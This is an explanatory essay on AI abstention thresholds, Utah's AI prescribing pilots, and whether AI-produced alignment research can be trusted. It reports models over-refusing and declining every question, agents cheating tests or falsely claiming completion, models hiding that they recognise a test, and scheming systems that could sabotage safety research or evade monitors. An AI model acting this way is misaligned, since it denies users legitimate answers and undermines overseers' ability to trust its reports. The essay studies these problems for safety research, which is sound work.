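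| Model and method | Coverage | Share of answers that are wrong | Right answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, consistency check | 99% → 70% | 28% → 13% | 71 → 61 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reward for declining | 100% → 58% | 32.5% → 18% | 67.5 → 48 |
| GPT-5 mini, prompt | 97% → 56% | 53% → 36% | 45 → 36 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained selector | 20% → 31% | 23% → 14.5% | 16 → 26 |

The first three methods reduced errors but also lost right answers. Jha and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B on medical exam questions, giving it 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.3 for declining. For every 100 questions, the model gave about 22 fewer wrong answers and about 20 fewer right ones. These figures are rough because the test had only around 100 questions.

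A smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, learned to decline every question at the same reward. When it answered every question, it got only 47% right, which would score −0.06 on average, while declining scores 0.3. A model that can't tell which of its answers are right therefore does best by declining everything. On open-ended mathematics problems, Jha and colleagues scored declining at −0.25 and a wrong answer at −1, but Granite didn't learn to decline. It almost never responded "I don't know" during training, so it had little chance to learn that declining scored better than an error.

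Zong and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, told them they would score 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, and gave them principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each refusal, they asked for the model's best guess. GPT-5 mini had withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. Models can be much less selective when given simpler instructions. When the researchers only told Llama-3-8B to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it answered just 0.2% of the questions.

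The models didn't follow the announced payoffs closely. Those payoffs make answering worthwhile above 70% confidence, and making the penalty for a wrong answer 100 times larger raises the threshold to more than 99%. Yet in a version without the principles, the larger penalty barely changed the share of wrong answers, which went from 41.8% to 42.5%. Making the reward for declining 100 times larger cut the share to 28.5%. Declining then earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, so GPT-5 mini should have declined every time, but it still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right. A validator therefore can't assume that a model told to answer only when it is more than 90% confident will do so.

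Terven and colleagues trained a selector that was the only method in the table to both raise coverage and reduce errors on trivia questions like those in its training. It did this by better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 instead of 0.78. On a second set of questions, its average score was slightly below zero, so declining every question would have scored better. That difference was too small to be sure of once the researchers had corrected the grades of some right answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong. Training the answering model itself with reinforcement learning gave no clear improvement.

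### What happens inside a model

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how models decide whether to answer or decline. Before a model writes anything, it has a score for each possible first word. The researchers took the highest score for a word that begins an answer and subtracted the highest score for one that begins a refusal, such as "unsure". The sign of this difference matched what the model then did about 98% of the time.

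In all ten models tested, a small share of the components, typically about 5%, strongly influenced this difference. The components that push towards answering are mostly in earlier layers, while those that push towards declining are mostly in later layers and often too weak to reverse the earlier push. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, even though their internal activity partly distinguished these from answerable ones.

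Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to read these components and decide whether a model should answer. The network was right 81% of the time, about 12 percentage points more often than the models' first-word scores, and it cut the rate of unnecessary refusals from 32% to 13%. So some confident errors occur even though the model contains information that could have prevented them.

The study covers only questions that the model had no way to answer, so it doesn't address wrong answers to answerable ones. One of its three question sets consists of questions with no definitive answer. Open conjectures have no known answer either, so a model that learns to decline such questions might also decline the ones where a correct answer would be most valuable for discovery.

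### Which answers a strict threshold removes

An unusual conclusion will often get a lower confidence score than a routine one, because less of what the system has learned supports it. If so, a strict confidence threshold removes the unusual conclusions first. For example, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its chance of solving each of the 87 open conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues analysed. If it had attempted only those with a forecast of at least 75%, it would have avoided 65 of its 78 failures but lost five of its nine solutions.

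Whether that is a good exchange depends on what a solution is worth. If a right answer gains V and a wrong one costs L, answering pays when

p > L/(V + L)

With V = 1 and L = 3, the threshold is 75%. If a right answer is worth 100 instead, the threshold falls to about 3%. Benchmarks that give every right answer one point can't reflect this difference.

Suppose a system suggests 50 unusual compounds, each with an independent 4% chance of working as a drug. A laboratory test costs $20,000, and a compound that works is worth $5 million. A 75% threshold would remove all 50. Testing them all would cost $1 million and find an average of two that work, worth $10 million. The chance of finding at least one is 87%. At these prices, any compound with more than a 0.4% chance of working is worth testing.

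Using the same threshold to decide which compounds to give to patients would be reckless, because about 48 of the 50 don't work and some might be harmful. The right threshold therefore depends on how the system's suggestions will be used. A system can show its low-confidence ideas to chemists, who will test them, but withhold them from doctors, who might act on them directly. The test also has to be accurate enough, because if it passes all the compounds that work and 5% of those that don't, more than half of the compounds that pass will still be useless.

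There is little direct evidence about how often thresholds remove valid new ideas, because the experiments on abstention used questions with known answers. They do show that a threshold can withhold many correct answers. At a threshold of 85%, the original confidence filter that Terven and colleagues tested released only two of 2,000 answers. Their selector released about 420 at the same threshold, of which about 370 were correct.

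Zong and colleagues found that their prompts reduced errors more for obscure facts than for well-known ones, which suggests that caution about unusual answers is often justified. But a new theorem differs from an obscure fact because a model may be able to derive it and be very confident in it, even if it is unexpected.

### Options between acceptance and rejection

A validator can also withhold a verdict, ask for more evidence or accept an output for a limited use that is easy to reverse. Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being valid, and accepting it gains $10,000 if it is valid and loses $30,000 if it isn't. Accepting it now loses $6,000 on average, and rejecting it gains nothing. Paying $1,000 for a conclusive test gains $5,000 on average, because the validator then accepts the claim only if it is valid.

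A test has no value if its result couldn't change the decision, and even one that could change it isn't always worth the cost. If the claim had a 99% chance of being valid, accepting it immediately would gain $9,600 on average, compared with $8,900 after paying for the test.

Withholding a verdict on an output differs from rejecting it because the output stays available to anyone who can determine whether it is correct. Waiting does little harm when nobody has to act, so mathematicians can leave a difficult proof undecided for years. A doctor with a sick patient has less time, since leaving the patient untreated also has consequences.

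Limited use makes sense when the possible losses are small and use provides evidence that validators can't get beforehand. They can then extend use in stages as evidence accumulates.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight:

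- A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
- Physicians review the decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th.
- A physician then checks a sample every week.

The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The pilot will last one year (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

Utah had already let a system from another company, Doctronic, renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. Reviewing each class separately matters because 250 correct renewals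 of blood pressure drugs would be weak evidence about antidepressants.

The Utah Department of Commerce describes these agreements as a way to gather evidence for 12 months before making permanent policy, not as an endorsement of the technology. Its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) answers a letter from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board, who raised concerns about the Doctronic pilot.

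The outputs in both pilots are routine, so loosening oversight is easier to justify. Physicians already know how to judge an acne prescription, and the 501st patient will probably resemble many of the first 500. Neither would be true of a system that proposed new treatments. Its record on ordinary cases would be poor evidence about its unusual proposals. A validator could loosen oversight separately for each kind of output. For example, a system might need only weekly checks on standard treatments but still need approval for anything unfamiliar.

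### What makes a trial informative

A trial is informative if a bad system would probably produce different results from a good one. If physicians find no errors among 500 patients, they can be 95% confident that the rate of detectable errors is at most about 0.6%. But the trial could still miss rare disasters. If a treatment seriously harms one patient in 10,000, there is only about a 5% chance that it will harm any of the 500.

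The people running a trial also need to measure the system separately from its safeguards. Suppose physicians correct five of the first 100 prescriptions and every patient does well. The system was still wrong 5% of the time, and once physicians check only a sample, they will miss most such errors. The trial should therefore record each prescription the system proposed as well as the one the patient received.

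A comparison group is often necessary too. Acne can improve without treatment, so patients' recovery doesn't by itself show that the system chose well. Comparing them with similar patients whose doctors prescribed in the usual way would provide better evidence. Deciding beforehand which results would end the trial also helps, since people who want it to continue may otherwise excuse bad results.

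### When harm cannot be reversed

Ending a trial prevents further harm but doesn't undo harm already done. A patient can stop using a cream that irritates their skin, but nobody can reverse a death or make leaked medical records private again. Limited use is therefore acceptable only if people could tolerate all the harm that might occur before someone notices a problem and ends the trial.

How well provisional acceptance limits harm depends heavily on how long the harm takes to appear. Suppose 1,000 new patients a week start taking a drug with a side effect that appears after six months. About 26,000 people will have started the drug before anyone sees the first case. Giving it to 100 people and waiting six months would expose far fewer, but might not reveal a rare side effect. Expanding in stages, with a long enough wait after each, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

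A decision can also become harder to reverse over time. A clinic can easily return to human prescribing a month after it adopts an AI system, but not after it has dismissed its doctors. Delay can cause irreversible harm as well, for example if patients die waiting for a treatment that works. A validator has to compare the risks of accepting and delaying instead of assuming that rejection is safe.

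Some outputs can't be tested in a small trial. A hundred volunteers can take a new drug while everyone else avoids it, but an engineered microbe that spreads from person to person won't stay among the volunteers. Nobody can withdraw a method for making a weapon once it is public. The validator needs enough evidence before the first use of such outputs, because the harm from a first failure could be impossible to contain or undo.

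## Accepting AI research on alignment that cannot be tested safely

An argument that a powerful AI system is safe also has to be right before anyone relies on it. AI systems already do much of the work in *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. According to Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), people wrote most of the research code by hand at the start of 2025. By the end of the year, Anthropic's Claude models wrote almost all of it, ran standard experiments and audited models for bad behaviour.

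The most useful result of this research would be a sound new argument that a stronger system is safe. People would have to judge an argument they might not have thought of, about a system more capable than any they have tested. They can't safely test the argument by switching the system on, because if the argument is wrong, the system might do irreversible harm or prevent people from correcting it.

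Rejecting every such argument is risky too. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith worries that AI will greatly speed up the development of more capable systems while making them safe still depends on slow, scarce human researchers. Unless developers slow down, those researchers may not have enough time.

### How a safety assessment could mislead everyone

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment without trying to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which Agent 0 helps people assess Agent 1. If Agent 1 passes, it helps assess Agent 2, and so on, up to systems far more capable than people. Each stage ends with an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not *scheming*, meaning covertly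 and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues assume that Agent 0 isn't scheming and ask what could still go wrong.

The plan needs every assessment to be right. If each one has an independent 2% chance of passing a dangerous agent, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten stages is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

The argument has three premises:

- Alignment research includes important tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
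- AI agents will make mistakes on these tasks, and people will find them harder to spot than human researchers' mistakes.
- Nobody can safely find the mistakes by deploying the system and watching what it does.

If all three are true, agents have to do these tasks well the first time, and human approval of their work doesn't show that they have.

### Tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues classify tasks by how well people can judge the results:

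| Kind of task | How well people can judge the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | There are clear criteria, and experts reliably agree | Proving a theorem |
| Fuzzy but easy to supervise | There are no clear criteria, but people judge well | Saying whether a picture shows a bus |
| Fuzzy and hard to supervise | There are no clear criteria, and people's judgement is systematically flawed | Deciding what tests on a weak model imply about a stronger one |

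Asking more experts corrects their random mistakes but not the systematic ones they share. If each expert has an independent 60% chance of choosing the wrong one of two answers, a majority vote among 101 experts will be wrong about 98% of the time.

Researchers can usually measure whether they have made a model more capable, but they can't safely measure whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance. Alignment researchers therefore use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models and *white-box* methods, which examine a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the model's behaviour in untested situations.

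Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists thought carried light, as evidence that experts can share a mistake. Physicists abandoned the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. The example shows that a whole field can be wrong, but it doesn't show how often alignment researchers are wrong. An experiment also helped correct the physicists' mistake, so the comparison is worrying only if alignment research lacks such experiments.

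People may struggle to check only the important judgements in research, even if most judgements, such as how to lay out a chart, hardly matter. Tasks that look well defined can still contain important judgements. For example, an agent that searches for ways to make a model misbehave has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct each test and how to interpret the results. A reviewer may not realise that one of these choices determined the conclusion.

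### Why AI mistakes may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why people may miss more mistakes in AI research than in human research:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- AI agents make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which could tell the model under test what the test is for.
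- Agents that share parameters and training data are likely to make the same mistakes.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry and may miss complicated connections between studies.
- A solution for very capable systems may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes those 80, reviewers will miss every remaining mistake, but these are the same 20 they would have missed before. Training makes the research worse only if it replaces noticeable mistakes with hidden ones. This could happen if an agent learns to make weak work look convincing.

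The second reason can also be an advantage, because if AI systems make different mistakes from people, they may notice mistakes that people miss, as AI reviewers did with formal statements of published theorems.

Current models make mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such tasks in 29% of samples. But researchers caught these failures, so the figures don't measure how many mistakes go unnoticed.

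### Why deployment can't correct the mistakes

In most fields, later experiments or practical failures eventually expose mistakes, but an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

*Alignment is not solved* gives a reason for more optimism. Automated research seems to be developing through many small improvements, so developers can adapt their safeguards along with their models. Small steps help if a mistake causes minor, visible problems before serious ones, but much less if a false assumption makes no difference until a model reaches some level of ability. For example, the assumption that a model can't tell when it is being tested is harmless while it is true, but researchers might keep relying on it after it becomes false.

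### Five studies with one shared flaw

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound by its own standards. Suppose five studies each pass a safe system 80% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will pass a safe system about 33% of the time and an unsafe one about 0.03% of the time. Five passes are therefore 1,024 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe.

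Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw that makes all five pass any system. The chances of five passes are then:

safe system: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.395

unsafe system: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.100

The evidence now favours safety by only about 4 to 1, which is what a single study would provide if it had no such flaw. The last column of the table shows what this means for a validator who began by thinking that the system was equally likely to be safe or unsafe:

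| Chance of a shared flaw | Odds in favour of safety from five passes | Remaining chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 32 to 1 | 3% |
| 10% | 4 to 1 | 20% |

Adding studies that share the same possible flaw can weaken the evidence for safety. At a 10% chance of a flaw, 20 passes out of 20 would favour safety by only about 1.1 to 1. Even a safe system would normally fail a few studies, so a perfect record mostly suggests that the studies are flawed. Four passes and one failure would favour safety by 64 to 1, making them much better evidence than five passes, because the failure rules out the flaw. Real flaws are rarely this simple, since they may affect some studies more than others.

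A validator can look for a shared flaw by running the studies on a model that researchers have deliberately made unsafe. If that model passes, something is wrong with the studies. If it fails, the studies can detect at least one kind of misbehaviour but may still miss another kind in a stronger model.

Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as two papers' use of the same measuring technique, but others are harder. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave, without anyone realising how much depends on it. Studies can also be independent in pairs but not as a group. If you toss two coins and note whether they match, knowing one of the three results doesn't help you predict either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third. The connections can also change suddenly. Many studies might assume that a model can't manipulate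 its own training, and they could all fail together if a new model learns to do so.

Basing the assessment on a few key studies would simplify the connections, but people would have to trust whoever chose the studies. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new, highly informative studies, which people could check more easily. A second agent would test the replacements by using them to predict the original conclusions. But if the original conclusions share a mistake, replacements that reproduce it will score well.

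Debate between AI systems can break a safety assessment into smaller claims, but Bowkis and colleagues think that existing methods can't properly recombine the answers when their uncertainties are correlated.

They also doubt that training on easier tasks will solve the problem. For example, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn to predict the wrong thing. Researchers could check whether agents have better judgement than this by testing them on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, since the agents wouldn't have seen the answers.

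### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful because some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. In some of this research, people try to improve a number, such as how often a model gives in to a user's false belief. Some resembles ordinary science, in which people can evaluate ideas with experiments or mathematics. The hardest kind to evaluate is *conceptual research*, which people can evaluate mainly by thinking about it, as in philosophy or predictions about the distant future. People have a much worse record of reaching agreement and making clear progress in this kind of work.

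Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that people can check with experiments or formal methods. Developers could then use large amounts of this work to improve how they evaluate conceptual research. The goal is an AI system that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. It wouldn't have to be far more capable than people, so its work should be easier to judge than a superintelligence's.

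One way to judge work that people can't grade is to study how an AI system generalises. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that a system trained on levels 1 and 2 would do well on level 3. The evidence is weak if level 3 requires a different kind of reasoning. A scheming system could also choose to do good work only on the levels it knows people can grade.

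*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment that supports the first half of Carlsmith's proposal. Teams of five AI agents had up to 48 hours to invent training methods that would reduce one of ten measurable faults, such as deception, in small language models. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents never saw. The agents usually had several benchmarks to improve on. When they had only one, the improvement didn't generalise.

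The best AI method also beat the best human idea for all seven faults on which 28 experienced researchers offered ideas. The comparison favored the AI, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the AI score was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, it shows that agents can find good methods when they can test which ones work.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether more novelty helped. For two faults, they ran extra agents and accepted a method only if an AI judge rated it novel enough. In a separate audit of the trained models' behaviour, the more novel method worked much better against power-seeking but worse against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The audit was needed because the novelty ratings couldn't have shown which method would work.

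In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging for the plan of having each system help align the next, but the audit is only a proxy for the model's behavior in use.

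None of this tests the second half of Carlsmith's proposal, in which better experiments lead to better judgements of conceptual work. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. A more basic objection is that people can't fully separate experimental research from conceptual research. An experiment can show that a method reduces deception on five benchmarks, but deciding whether those benchmarks represent the deception that matters is a conceptual judgement.

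Carlsmith expects companies to work hard on such problems, because the same problems make it difficult to automate biology, business strategy and the development of more capable AI. But mistakes in those fields usually do less harm, and companies might find solutions too late. Their incentives also help little if AI systems are scheming, because those systems might do good work in biology while sabotaging or withholding alignment research.

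### Whether less automation would be enough

Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton argue in *Automation collapse* that people can't avoid the hard part of alignment research by letting AI do the research and then testing what it produces. Suppose an AI system invents a new training method, and people accept it because the models it produces pass a set of tests. They need a reason to believe that an unsafe model would have failed, and the test results alone can't provide one.

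They could look for that reason by studying the new method and the AI system's explanation of why it works. This means checking the system's reasoning as well as its results, which may be very difficult. Alternatively, they could argue that the whole arrangement would catch any unsafe model, given what the AI researcher can do and how the tests work. But then people have designed a safety method themselves and left AI to fill in the details. Irving and colleagues call this a collapse, and conclude that the arrangement needs a written safety argument in advance, just as any other method that people design does.

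If people have a convincing argument of this kind, it may also apply to a simpler arrangement. For example, an AI researcher might have wide freedom to design *honeypots*, which are situations that tempt a model to misbehave. If the argument shows that the researcher would find a honeypot for any unsafe model, developers might be able to train one model to rewrite situations until another misbehaves. This model would be easier to analyse and contain than the researcher, and a weaker, cheaper model might be enough.

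The need for a prior argument is convincing, but it doesn't always follow that people can automate less. People have good reasons to trust a proof checker, but they may still need a powerful AI system to find proofs. Similarly, a good test of training methods might not help anyone invent a good method. In the comments on the essay, one of its authors says that a simpler arrangement is worth looking for but won't always be possible. Another comment extends the main argument to human reviewers. If safety depends on people accepting only sound AI-written arguments, someone needs a reason to think they will, especially when the arguments are unlike any they have judged before.

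According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, current uses of AI in safety work, such as monitoring and auditing models, still follow methods that people wrote. The experiment by Chen and colleagues goes further, because agents invented the training methods, which were then judged by their benchmark scores. Confidence in those methods therefore depends on how well people understand the benchmarks.

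### Judging the output and judging the process

When people can't judge an argument well, they can also examine how someone produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook. A reader can try to follow the physics, or ask whether the professors who wrote it have good reputations and whether other physicists reviewed it.

The two kinds of evidence affect each other. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because few people could invent a story so detailed and consistent. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a code review that would miss deliberately hidden bugs may still be enough if the employer has good evidence that the programmer isn't hiding any.

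For AI systems, evidence about the process can come from their written reasoning or their internal activity. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful ways to monitor AI systems could become less effective as AI develops. There are already signs of this. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

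This makes white-box methods more important, but they aren't ready to replace reading what a model writes. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, said its white-box methods were not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. These methods can still catch some problems that other monitoring misses.

One such method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of internal activity and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its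 output.

The training rewards descriptions for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not directly for being true, so the two copies could in principle succeed with a description that misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their audit findings with other methods. A validator who had only the description would have much less reason to trust it.

Even a perfect tool of this kind could show only that an AI researcher believes its own safety argument. That would rule out deliberate sabotage, but the argument could still be wrong, as physicists' sincere belief in the aether was. Bowkis and colleagues already assume that the agents aren't scheming, so evidence of honesty doesn't answer their argument.

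### What developers check before relying on AI-produced evidence

Anthropic has held one form of AI safety testing to a human standard. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describe a goal of building an internal system to find *jailbreaks*, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. The system's findings had to be at least as substantial as those of all the outside participants in the company's *bug bounty*, which pays people to find jailbreaks. Anthropic compared the two on its safeguards against biological weapons, using bounties that ran from April to September 2026, and marked the goal complete in October.

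This requirement is sensible because anyone can confirm a jailbreak by trying it, and the human results provide an independent comparison. But matching the results of hundreds of people doesn't show that no jailbreaks remain, and no comparable human results exist for an argument that a future system won't scheme.

Chen and colleagues set several conditions for accepting a method in their experiment. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, and AI monitors compared the description with the code and looked for forbidden shortcuts. A separate program then scored the trained model. These aren't Anthropic's conditions for releasing a model, but they show what such checks can and can't catch.

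After the runs, the researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had only rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the cheats became a final result. The check for damage to a model's other abilities was less strict. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten final models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but every model still passed. The check used only 200 test prompts, too few to distinguish drops of that size from chance.

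Developers can also let outsiders test their claims. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) point out that developers now oversee their internal agents mainly with AI monitors, often built from the developers' own models. They propose that independent evaluators work inside the company and test specific claims, such as that the monitors cover every internal use and would detect a rogue agent. OpenAI has agreed to a first pilot. Evaluators could test the detection claim by having an agent misbehave in a controlled setting and checking whether the monitors report it, but they have no equally direct test for a claim about a system that nobody has built yet.
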